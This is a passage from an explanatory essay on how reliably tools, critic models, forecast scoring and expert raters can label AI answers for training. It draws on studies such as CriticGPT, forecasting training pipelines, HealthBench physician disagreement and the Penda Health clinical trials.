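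Execution made a much larger difference on the programming pairs. Without it, both judges in the table did worse than chance, usually preferring the program that failed. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the models favored code written in a style like their own. Running the programs removed this preference and raised agreement by 34 to 40 points.

Other results were less encouraging. The researchers collected 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve. With tools, agreement stayed around 56%, and the detailed prompt without tools did better than every version with tools. On simple programming tasks, where GPT-4-class judges already scored above 97%, adding execution lowered agreement by up to nine points. The researchers think the added components may have introduced errors. When they gave GPT-4o search and a code interpreter without the surrounding steps, it didn't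 improve noticeably on any of the four sets they tried.

Every test pair in the study had a known answer. The team inserted the factual errors themselves, and the programming and mathematics problems came with solutions. They also mostly chose material on which experts agree, so that they could trust the labels. The study therefore measures how often a tool recovers a known answer, but not how the same tools affect labels on two forecasts about a knee, where nobody could have computed the agreement figure. An 81% score on the Leaning Tower and similar subjects is not even a rough estimate for that case.

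### Pointing out flaws

A critic usually quotes the part of the answer it objects to, so the rater only has to judge the objection. This can work even if the rater would never have found the flaw. For example, noticing that a function wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year takes expertise, but a rater can confirm the error in a few seconds once the critic points it out.

Critique works less well when the flaw isn't in any particular place or the rater can't confirm it. For the knee question, a critic might object that the answer ignores the patient's age, and the rater can check whether it does. But the rater can't check an objection that the prediction is wrong, because that is another opinion about the future.

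The best-known test of critiques is from 2024, when OpenAI's models were much weaker than today's. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to find faults in answers, mainly programs. For most of the training data, contractors inserted a subtle bug into a program written by ChatGPT and described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and OpenAI used those rankings to train CriticGPT the same way it trained ChatGPT.

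Inserting bugs gave the contractors a known error to check each critique against. They agreed much more often about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about other qualities, such as completeness. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did far worse in OpenAI's automated tests. So CriticGPT depended heavily on raters who knew the answer in advance.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 63% of comparisons. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone. But invented bugs remained a problem, and a rater who believes one may mark down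 a correct program.

OpenAI also ran the critic on training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This is good evidence that critiques reveal missed errors, but the two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% comes only from answers the critic had flagged and some reviewers may have believed the critique too readily.

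### The contest problems

McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques help people choose the correct answer, which is closer to what a rater does. They had ChatGPT attempt hard programming-contest problems repeatedly until each problem had one solution that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors saw both solutions, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the one that worked without being able to run the code.

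The critiques did not help significantly. The harder the problem, the less often contractors chose correctly, with or without a critique. The researchers attribute this to the critic having used much less computation than ChatGPT. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, while the critic had only one attempt to find the fault in an incorrect one. They used an early version of the critic and didn't investigate whether much more computation would have helped it.

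The raters failed because they lacked the skill to judge the programs, since both were on the screen and the contest's tests had already shown which one passed. A rater allowed to run those tests could have answered correctly without understanding either program. The result shows that a critique may help little when the rater can't follow the reasoning, even if the question has a definite answer that a computer can find.

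Later work has only partly revised this picture. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI built on newer models. It can open a program's whole project and run code. With these abilities, a GPT-5 reviewer found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which suggests that the comments are often useful, although a programmer can ignore a real problem or "fix" an imaginary one.

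The same team varied how much computation the reviewer could use. With a small fraction of the computation used by the model that wrote the code, the reviewer still found a large share of the known serious problems. This counts against the idea that a critic always needs about as much computation as the model it is checking. But when the reviewer had less computation, its performance fell more on code written by a model than on code written by people, which fits the 2024 explanation better.

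The reviewer worked on ordinary software changes, and no rater had to choose between two difficult solutions, so neither finding comes from a repeat of the contest experiment. The test also counted only problems that people had already confirmed. As Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge, it can't be used to determine whether a report of a new problem is correct, so somebody still has to check it.

### What follows for missing information

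There is a simple argument that none of these tools can help when information is missing:

1. A rater's verdict can draw only on the question, the answers, whatever else the rater can obtain before the deadline, and the rater's own reasoning and guesses.
2. Search returns pages that already exist. Running a program returns the consequences of its code and inputs. A critique draws on the answer, on what the critic learned in training, and on anything the critic looked up or ran.
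3. Everything the tools return is therefore obtainable before the deadline.
4. When information is missing, nothing obtainable before the deadline settles the answer, even for an ideal judge.

So the tools can't determine whether such an answer is correct. At best, they can raise the rater's accuracy to the ceiling, which was 70% for the knee.

The argument is valid, but the fourth premise is a definition that doesn't identify which questions have missing information, and a developer could easily put a question in the wrong group. The second premise is a factual claim about the tools, and it has some support. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) surveyed methods in which models use written feedback to improve their answers. They conclude that when a model's errors come from gaps in its knowledge, its own criticism can't identify what is missing,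 and that feedback based on tools can, but only in fields with something reliable to check against. Their survey is mostly about models correcting themselves, but a rater who reads a critique depends on the same sources of information.

Suppose a developer runs SAFE on the two answers about the knee anyway. It searches for "this patient's knee will need replacing within ten years" and finds average rates for people with arthritis. No page mentions this patient, so SAFE marks the claim as unsupported. It marks the opposite claim as unsupported too. If the first answer also contains eight supported facts about arthritis and the second contains five, a rater who counts supported facts will choose the first. The tool has then changed the label for a reason unrelated to whether the patient will need an operation.

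### Better tools and the moving boundary

One objection is that people have often been wrong about what can't be checked. A rater in 2021 might have called a subtle security flaw in a large project uncheckable because nobody had time to read all the code. An automated reviewer can now find some of these flaws in minutes. If search engines and critics keep improving, they may also be able to find or use information that seems to be missing today.

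This is right about many questions. The contest problems, the Lojban translations and SAFE's mistake about *City of God* all had answers that someone could find. Better tools should make more labels for such questions reliable, and a developer shouldn't give up on a question just because its current raters find it difficult.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models are better critics, but that their own answers are harder to criticize. Whether raters gain or lose overall as models get larger depends on which effect is stronger, and the 2022 finding doesn't settle that for current models.

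A tool can also collect new evidence and so make more answers checkable. For example, an AI agent might phone the two people who made an agreement in 1987 and ask what they remember, which could make the answer much easier to judge. This fits the argument, because the agent has changed what evidence the rater can obtain before the deadline. The scan of the patient's knee did the same.

For the knee, a better critic might notice something in the X-ray that specialists overlook, and the 70% figure would then have been too low. To discover this, a developer would again need old cases with known outcomes, because neither the critic's stated confidence nor raters' opinions of its explanation can establish it. If the critic were right on 80% of those cases, the developer could reasonably use it for new patients, but would still expect about one in five of those labels to be wrong.

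## Forecasts, whose deciding events have not happened

A developer may be able to find old cases with known outcomes for forecasts about knees. Most forecasts have no such cases, so the developer must either judge the forecast without knowing the outcome or wait for the event.

Suppose a user asks in March whether a city's new tram line will open by the end of December. One answer gives a 70% chance, another gives 95%, and both explain their reasoning well. The rater has to choose between them in March, before the outcome is known.

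### What a rater can judge in March

The rater can check the base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened. If an answer states that seven of the country's last ten tram lines opened on time, the rater can look up all ten. The rater can also check whether the answer describes the contractor's progress report accurately, and whether it leaves out something important, such as a strike that began last week.

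Choosing the right base rate is harder. Perhaps seven of the ten lines opened on time, but only two of the five with tunnels did, and this line has a short tunnel. The rater can confirm both counts but cannot look up which group is the better guide.

A rater can also check whether the probabilities fit together. An answer that gives a 70% chance of opening by December and a 60% chance of opening by the following March contradicts itself, because a line that opens by December has also opened by March. For risks that build up over time, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, use a formula familiar to actuaries:

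P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

f is the chance of the event in one period, and T is the number of periods. The formula assumes that f stays the same and the periods are independent. A 1% chance of nuclear war each year then comes to 63.4% over a century. Some people add the yearly chances and get 100%, or average them and get 1%, and a rater with a calculator can catch both mistakes.

But an incoherent forecast can be more accurate than a coherent one. Suppose a forecaster puts a risk at 50% over five years and 60% over 25 years. By the formula, the five-year forecast implies a 25-year risk of 97%. If the true five-year risk is 15%, though, the 25-year risk is about 56%, which is much closer to the incoherent 60% than to the coherent 97%. Tetlock and colleagues warn that errors can offset each other in this way.

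The written reasoning may not be a reliable guide either. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that an AI agent can write a coherent chain of steps that doesn't support its conclusion. They consider this especially hard to detect in forecasting, where nobody knows the outcome yet.

These checks let a rater reject a careless forecast. They can't show whether the tram line will open on time, and both answers might pass all of them.

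### Scoring the forecast in January

Once December is over, the developer can score both answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the true probability in March was 70%, meaning the chance given everything obtainable at that time. The two answers then have these losses:

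| Answer | Line opens on time | Line opens late | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |

The last column weights the two outcomes by 0.7 and 0.3. For a true probability p and a stated probability f, the expected loss is:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

No forecaster can remove p(1 − p), which is 0.21 here. The other term penalizes stating a probability other than the true one, and it is 0.0625 for the 95% answer. This penalty is zero only when f equals p, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the true probability. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

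Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. A forecaster who always gave the true probability would average 0.21 on events with a 70% chance and 0.0475 on events with a 95% chance.

A single outcome does not reliably show which of the two answers is the better forecast. The line opens on time 70% of the time, and when it does, the 95% answer has the lower loss. A developer who waits until January and prefers whichever answer has the lower loss will therefore usually choose the worse forecast.

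Collecting more of these labels doesn't fix the problem if they record only the winner. Over 1,000 similar events, the 95% answer would win about 700 times, and the reward model would score it ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher. An answer of 100% would beat 95% just as often, so training on these labels would push the model toward certainty. The labels also need to record how much each answer wins or loses by. In ten typical events, the 95% answer wins seven times by 0.0875 and loses three times by 0.4125, so it ends up 0.625 behind.

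The average difference between the two answers is 0.0625 per event, but for a single event it has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.229. Over n independent events, the standard error of the average is 0.229/√n. A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously once it reaches two standard errors:

0.0625 = 2 × 0.229/√n, so n ≈ 54

Even after 54 comparable events, the worse forecaster would be ahead about 2% of the time. Telling apart closer forecasts, such as 70% and 75%, would take about 1,340 events by the same standard.

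The events also have to be independent. If one contractor is building all 54 tram lines and goes bankrupt, the delays are closer to one piece of evidence than to 54. Scott Alexander's blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes a similar problem with forecasts of AI progress. Top forecasters have underestimated that progress year after year, but some experts think this could be a single large error, because AI capabilities tend to advance together.

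### Training on resolved events

A developer can collect far more than 54 outcomes by asking a model about thousands of events. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this with archived news, so they didn't have to wait for the events. Their pipeline picks a date and uses articles published by then to generate a yes-or-no question about a later event. The model sees only articles published by that date and gives a probability. A separate model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then reads later articles and decides whether the event happened, without seeing the forecast.

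The events were days to several weeks away, and all of them happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, the point where its training data ends, so that data should not contain the outcomes.

The reward is the log score, another proper scoring rule. It equals the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. For each question, the model writes four separate lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

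Suppose the four probabilities are 50%, 70%, 80% and 95%, and the event doesn't happen. The rewards are −0.69, −1.20, −1.61 and −3.00 and average −1.63, so the 95% attempt is 1.37 below average. If the event does happen, the same attempt is only 0.28 above average. Over many questions, the model does best by saying 95% only when the event is very likely.

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, on 5,120 questions from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested it on later questions, 500 from their own pipeline and 293 that people wrote for the forecasting site Metaculus. The calibration error comes from sorting forecasts into ten groups by stated probability and averaging the gaps between those probabilities and how often the events happened.

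| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

On the Metaculus questions, training lowered the Brier score by 27% and roughly halved the calibration error. The trained model also beat a model seven times its size. Taking the median of seven answers from the untrained model helped much less, giving a Brier score of 0.239.

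Before training, however, the model was barely better than a forecaster who says 50% to everything, so it could improve a lot just by dropping unjustified confidence. Good calibration also doesn't require much skill. If 40% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The improvement on the Metaculus questions is better evidence, because people wrote those questions independently of the training pipeline.

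In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) waited for real outcomes instead. Every day their system collects possible events from 72 websites, uses templates to turn them into yes-or-no questions, and keeps 500 after removing poor or repetitive ones. One example is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84 to 85°F on April 18. At 8 p.m. the model searches the web at least once and gives a probability. At 8:30 the next evening the system looks up the outcomes and fills in the rewards, which are negative Brier scores. It then uses the stored attempts to update the model.

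Han and colleagues trained three small models for eight days, then tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, meaning how often the event went the way the model considered more likely, generally rose over the eight days, while Brier scores and calibration errors fell. This setup makes it hard for a model to score well from memorized answers, because the events it forecasts have not happened yet.

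The model can still use someone else's forecast. Han and colleagues allowed it to search prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices reflect the crowd's estimate. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to look up that estimate, which is useful to a user but wouldn't help on a question that no market covers.

### Rewarding the reasoning instead

Outcomes give little information about how well a model reasoned. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts by AI agents at 30 live questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, for errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes in probability. Agents predicted the right outcome about as often in attempts with errors as in attempts without them. Chai, Liao and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a lucky guess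 can be correct and a well-supported forecast can be wrong.

They therefore replaced outcomes with a rubric, a list of criteria for the reasoning. Another language model scores each stage of the work on how well the forecasting model searches for information, weighs sources, separates facts from assumptions, justifies its probabilities and keeps an accurate record of its findings. Each criterion gets zero, one or two points. A serious violation, such as inventing a fact, reduces the reward for that stage to −1 whatever its other scores. The rewards don't depend on how events turn out, so they are available immediately.

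On 126 Polymarket questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.221 and the best trained version had 0.147, close to the market's 0.134. Rubric training produced only part of this gain. Letting the model summarize its findings and clear its working memory lowered the score to 0.193 without training. Training on examples of that procedure lowered it to 0.162, and rubric training then lowered it to 0.147 with one algorithm and 0.160 with another. Both rubric-trained versions predicted one fewer outcome correctly than the version trained only on examples. On ForecastBench, another set of forecasting questions, rubric training lowered the score from 0.192 to 0.151 or 0.176, depending on the algorithm.

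The results suggest that a model can improve at forecasting without seeing outcomes, although the samples are small. They also cast some doubt on the argument for the rubric, because if attempts with reasoning errors are right just as often as those without, it isn't clear that penalizing the errors will make forecasts more accurate. The comparison used only 30 questions, however, and may have missed a real difference. Chai and colleagues still needed resolved questions to find out whether the rubric had helped.

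### Where waiting falls short

The knee patient's forecast takes ten years to resolve, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model many times. The outcome of a ten-year forecast made in 2016 would already be known, but a current model's training data may include it. Xu and colleagues distinguish this leakage through training from a second kind, in which later information gets into the material the model is given when it makes the forecast. For example, a news page updated after the event can reveal the outcome even if the training data did not include it.

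Leakage limits how far ahead a developer can test a model today. If the model's training data ended a year ago, a test without leakage can cover at most one year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the ideal experiment as removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then having it make forecasts. A developer could try to build such a model by training it only on old texts, but this would work only if no later information got in.

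Waiting also favors questions that resolve quickly and clearly. Han and colleagues discarded an average of 35.65% of their questions across five days because they couldn't retrieve the outcomes on time. Some sources published late, and some events were postponed or canceled. Turtel and colleagues also discarded questions that their automated judge couldn't settle with high confidence.

Discarding questions whose outcomes can't be confirmed can change the proportion of events that happened in the remaining set. Suppose 40 of 100 events happen, and news articles confirm 38 of them. The developer can confirm only 40 of the 60 that don't happen, because newspapers rarely report that an event, such as a merger announcement, hasn't occurred. In the remaining set, 38 of 78 events happened, so a model trained on it would learn a base rate of 49% instead of 40%. Neither paper shows that this occurred,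 but a developer should check for it.

Some forecasts are too vague to score. If someone predicts that "the tram will transform the city center," people could still disagree in ten years about whether it did. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy found that vagueness was a frequent problem in old long-range forecasts. A precise forecast can also become impossible to check, for example if a government agency stops measuring the variable in question. Developers then need another way to score questions that never resolve.

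With advice, as with the car repair, nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. Asking for two conditional forecasts doesn't solve this. Suppose a shop owner asks whether to sign a lease beside the tram stop. The model might give the shop an 80% chance of surviving if she signs and 60% if she doesn't, but only the forecast for the choice she makes can be scored. Over many shops, the developer could score both kinds, but owners who sign may also have more money or experience, so the difference between the groups wouldn't measure the effect of signing. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* makes the same point about elections: a weak economy can help the opposition win and then continue after the vote, even if the new government did nothing to cause it. A randomized trial can estimate an average effect. A simulation can replay the same situation with one thing changed, but its outcome may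 differ from the real one.

### Expert forecasts over 25 years

If waiting takes too long, a developer could have experts judge long-range forecasts instead, but there is little evidence on how accurate their judgments would be. Tetlock and colleagues studied predictions that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons over the next five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 predictions also covered which countries would change their borders. The 25-year predictions from 1997 could not be fully scored until 2022. A developer who asked a 25-year question today would have to wait until 2051 to score the answers.

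In one study, specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy tended to fall as forecasts looked further ahead, and it fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage at shorter range. Experts' short-range records might therefore give a developer some idea of where their longer-range labels will be accurate. But the study doesn't provide a general rate of decline that a developer could apply to medicine or city planning.

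The researchers also chose questions that forecasters had a reasonable chance of answering correctly. They asked about borders and nuclear arsenals, which change slowly and so are easier to predict than who will be US president in 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study had small samples, crude measures of expertise, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule. They present it as a reason for further research, not as proof that long-range forecasting works.

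Skilled forecasters can predict somewhat further ahead than others with the same reliability. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) cites a 2015 study of superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. At 300 days ahead, they could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days.

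### How models compare with expert forecasters

Language models have quickly caught up with human superforecasters on short-range questions. Early in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead on ForecastBench, which the institute runs. It projected parity for November, with a wide margin of error. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

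The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for the difficulty of the newer questions, but says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It plans a new round with superforecasters.

Results also depend on the type of question. ForecastBench generates some questions from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, for which a model can quickly calculate base rates. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often concern unusual events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported a Brier score of about 0.039 for superforecasters on the market questions in April, against 0.059 for the best AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. By July, Cassi's system ranked above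 the superforecaster median on these questions as well.

A high score on market questions may partly reflect the market price. In the forum post *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 ForecastBench forecasters did worse than the price they received with each question. After a correction for the number of forecasters tested, none clearly did better than the price, including Cassi's system and the superforecaster median. A forecaster who copied every price would therefore have looked excellent.

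Direct competitions also suggest near parity. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a separate Metaculus contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. People still took the top four individual places in the summer 2026 contest, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the professionals.

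This record covers questions that resolve within weeks or months. It doesn't establish how accurate models are over 10 or 25 years, and the study by Tetlock and colleagues tested only people. Astral Codex Ten also reports that in late 2026 experts still thought models were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and that about a year earlier models had done significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions.

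A developer could already use a good forecasting system as a rater aid. Suppose the system gives the tram line a 75% chance of opening on time, and the rater prefers whichever answer is closer to that estimate. The rater will choose 70% over 95%, as they would with any estimate below the midpoint of 82.5%. The actual outcome would favor the 95% answer seven times out of ten. For this pair, a reasonably accurate estimate in March makes a better label than a single outcome in January.

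But the model being trained would learn the forecasting system's mistakes along with its skill, and the developer can measure those mistakes only on questions that resolve soon enough for the developer to collect the outcomes.

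## Medical advice, where expert approval and patient outcomes can differ

A parent asks a chat assistant whether a three-year-old with a runny nose and a mild fever needs an antibiotic. One answer recommends rest and fluids and lists the warning signs that call for a clinic visit. The other recommends amoxicillin, a common antibiotic. A label that favors the first answer could record any of three things:

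- the answer agrees with treatment guidelines
- physicians approve of it
- the child will do better by following it

A rater can compare the answer with a guideline in a few minutes, and a developer can hire physicians to say whether they approve, but neither check shows what will happen to the child. Most children recover from a cold whatever they take, so even a label based on a phone call two weeks later would reveal little about the advice.

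Guidelines leave many medical questions unsettled, so physicians' approval is the practical choice of label. Its usefulness depends on how much physicians agree with one another and on whether patients benefit from the advice physicians approve.

### How often physicians agree

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well language models answer health questions. Physicians judged whether models' answers met written criteria, such as referring emergencies or asking for missing context. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyzed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians.

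Each case in the data is one answer judged on one criterion, usually by two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Their 77.5% agreement is better than chance, but random marking would already produce about 65%.

Little of the disagreement comes from a few unusually strict physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas estimated that differences in strictness account for 2.4% of the variation in the labels, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The other 81.8% is specific to the case. When they removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

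The 81.8% includes more than disagreement. The statistical model has no separate term for the answer, so this share also includes cases where one answer really was better than another and both physicians saw it. When two physicians split, one label is 1 and the other 0, which gives a sample variance of 0.5. They split in 22.5% of cases, so the average variance within a pair is about 0.11, compared with a total variance of 0.18. By this rough calculation, disagreement makes up about 60% of all the variation in the labels.

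A separate group of physicians had tagged some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. This allowed Borgohain and Mariathas to compare disagreement across 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases with disagreement | Odds of disagreement, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

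Missing context or unclear wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement (the chance of disagreement divided by the chance of agreement). Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect, but the 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio is 0.82 to 1.25, so a small effect in either direction is possible.

These tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from physicians who would judge the same answer differently on another day. No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread borderline breast biopsies agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

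### Why agreement doesn't make an answer checkable

Ideal judges would all give the knee patient the same verdict, even though it is wrong 30% of the time. No one can infer that error rate from their agreement.

The HealthBench results fit this. Physicians agreed about as often on questions that medicine hasn't settled as on questions with no uncertainty. One likely reason is that many criteria concern what the answer contains. Two physicians can agree that an answer is suitably cautious about a new drug without knowing whether the drug works. Disagreement was lowest, at 19.2%, on the group of criteria about hedging.

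Physicians can also disagree about an answer that could be checked. If they disagree because the question leaves out the patient's age or other medicines, the patient could often supply the missing fact. A developer who keeps only the answers on which physicians agree would therefore throw out many that one follow-up question could settle, while still keeping many whose correctness nobody knows.

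### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

HealthBench's physicians gave yes-or-no judgments on narrow criteria, which left little room for differences in strictness. Experts who give broader ratings can differ much more. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers from four language models. The researchers wrote the prompts, which described problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations and eating disorders. The psychiatrists practiced together for 90 minutes, then separately rated each answer from one to five on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

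The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers. For a single psychiatrist's ratings, it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the quality being rated. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 indicates poor reliability.

Raters disagreed most about answers on hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, and least about answers on attention-deficit disorder. The gap was modest, with ratings deviating from their average by about 0.6 points for suicide and 0.46 for attention-deficit disorder, but the labels were still least consistent where a bad answer could do the most harm.

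Reliability was lowest for ratings of how clearly an answer stated the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a two because they didn't explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. When the more lenient psychiatrist gave a four, the stricter one gave a two in 163 of 170 cases.

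The developer could probably remove much of this disagreement by requiring an explicit reminder, which all three psychiatrists could check for. Jafari and colleagues are skeptical of forcing agreement, because each psychiatrist had a defensible view of good care and some would have to give theirs up. The labels would also record only whether the reminder was there, not whether it helps a person in crisis.

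In interviews, the psychiatrists described two problems that no instruction can fix. A reassuring answer might feel supportive today but delay treatment for years, and raters have to guess who is asking. One psychiatrist said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Such guessing could also explain why missing context raised disagreement in HealthBench.

Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent the whole profession, and a different panel might agree more. But the study shows that expert credentials and a shared scale don't guarantee consistent labels.

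### AI Consult at Penda Health

To learn whether patients benefit from what physicians approve, researchers need both physicians' judgments and patients' outcomes from the same clinics. Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, collected both. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has about three years of medical training. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green signal for no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one.

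Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer thought he had a cold, but she got a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. Through her stethoscope, she heard a sign of a heart defect. A specialist soon confirmed the defect, which gave the alert a reliable delayed label. Most primary care visits don't end with such a clear answer.

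*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had a tool called AI Consult with colleagues who didn't. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which visits had involved the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult. OpenAI funded the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

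A year later, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomized trial of an AI tool for clinicians. The paper appeared in *Nature Medicine*, and the Gates Foundation funded the trial. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. When the clinician had the tool, the odds that the panel considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high, and the odds for the treatment plan 1.71 times as high. The notes were also more complete. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician didn't.

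| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January 30 to April 18, 2025 | April 22 to July 16, 2025 |
| Tool | AI Consult, version 2, with GPT-4o | AI Consult, version 2.0, with the May 2025 release of GPT-4o |
| Assignment | By clinician, at random within each clinic | By clinician, at random |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching and personal feedback from March | No added incentives |
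| Visits in the comparison | Nearly 40,000 | 9,347 |
| Follow-up | Call after 8 days, answered by about 39% | Calls on days 3 and 14, about 1% lost |
| Poor outcomes with the tool | 3.8% not feeling better | 2.2% treatment failure |
| Poor outcomes without the tool | 4.3% not feeling better | 2.0% treatment failure |

The two studies tested nearly the same tool, so a change of version probably doesn't explain the results. The results are also consistent, since physicians in both studies preferred the care given with AI Consult and neither study found a statistically significant difference in patient outcomes.

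Comparing the trial's two failure rates directly can be misleading because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 585 of the 675 patients were in the group without AI Consult. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The 23% decrease in treatment failures reported by Michigan Public is this adjusted estimate. The unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

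Agweyu and colleagues also looked at whether clinicians followed accepted practice for particular conditions. Although the panel's general approval rose, the study found no clear improvement in how clinicians used antibiotics for fever, used malaria drugs or diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of these groups were small, with only 315 patients in the antibiotic comparison.

### What the physicians could see

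The physicians in both studies judged written notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the 2025 study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If a clinician examined a child's breathing but didn't write it down, a physician reading the notes might count that as an error. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fuller notes rather than better care.

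The physicians in the 2025 study also agreed only moderately about what counted as an error, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29 for two physicians. Their disagreement is unlikely to have created the difference between the groups, because the physicians didn't know who had used the tool, and random mistakes in judging usually make a real difference look smaller.

The improvement was larger when language models rated the same kind of notes. Treatment errors were 22% lower with AI Consult in GPT-4.1's ratings, compared with 13% lower in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because a language model had also advised the clinicians. A developer who uses a model as the rater could get inflated ratings for the same reason.

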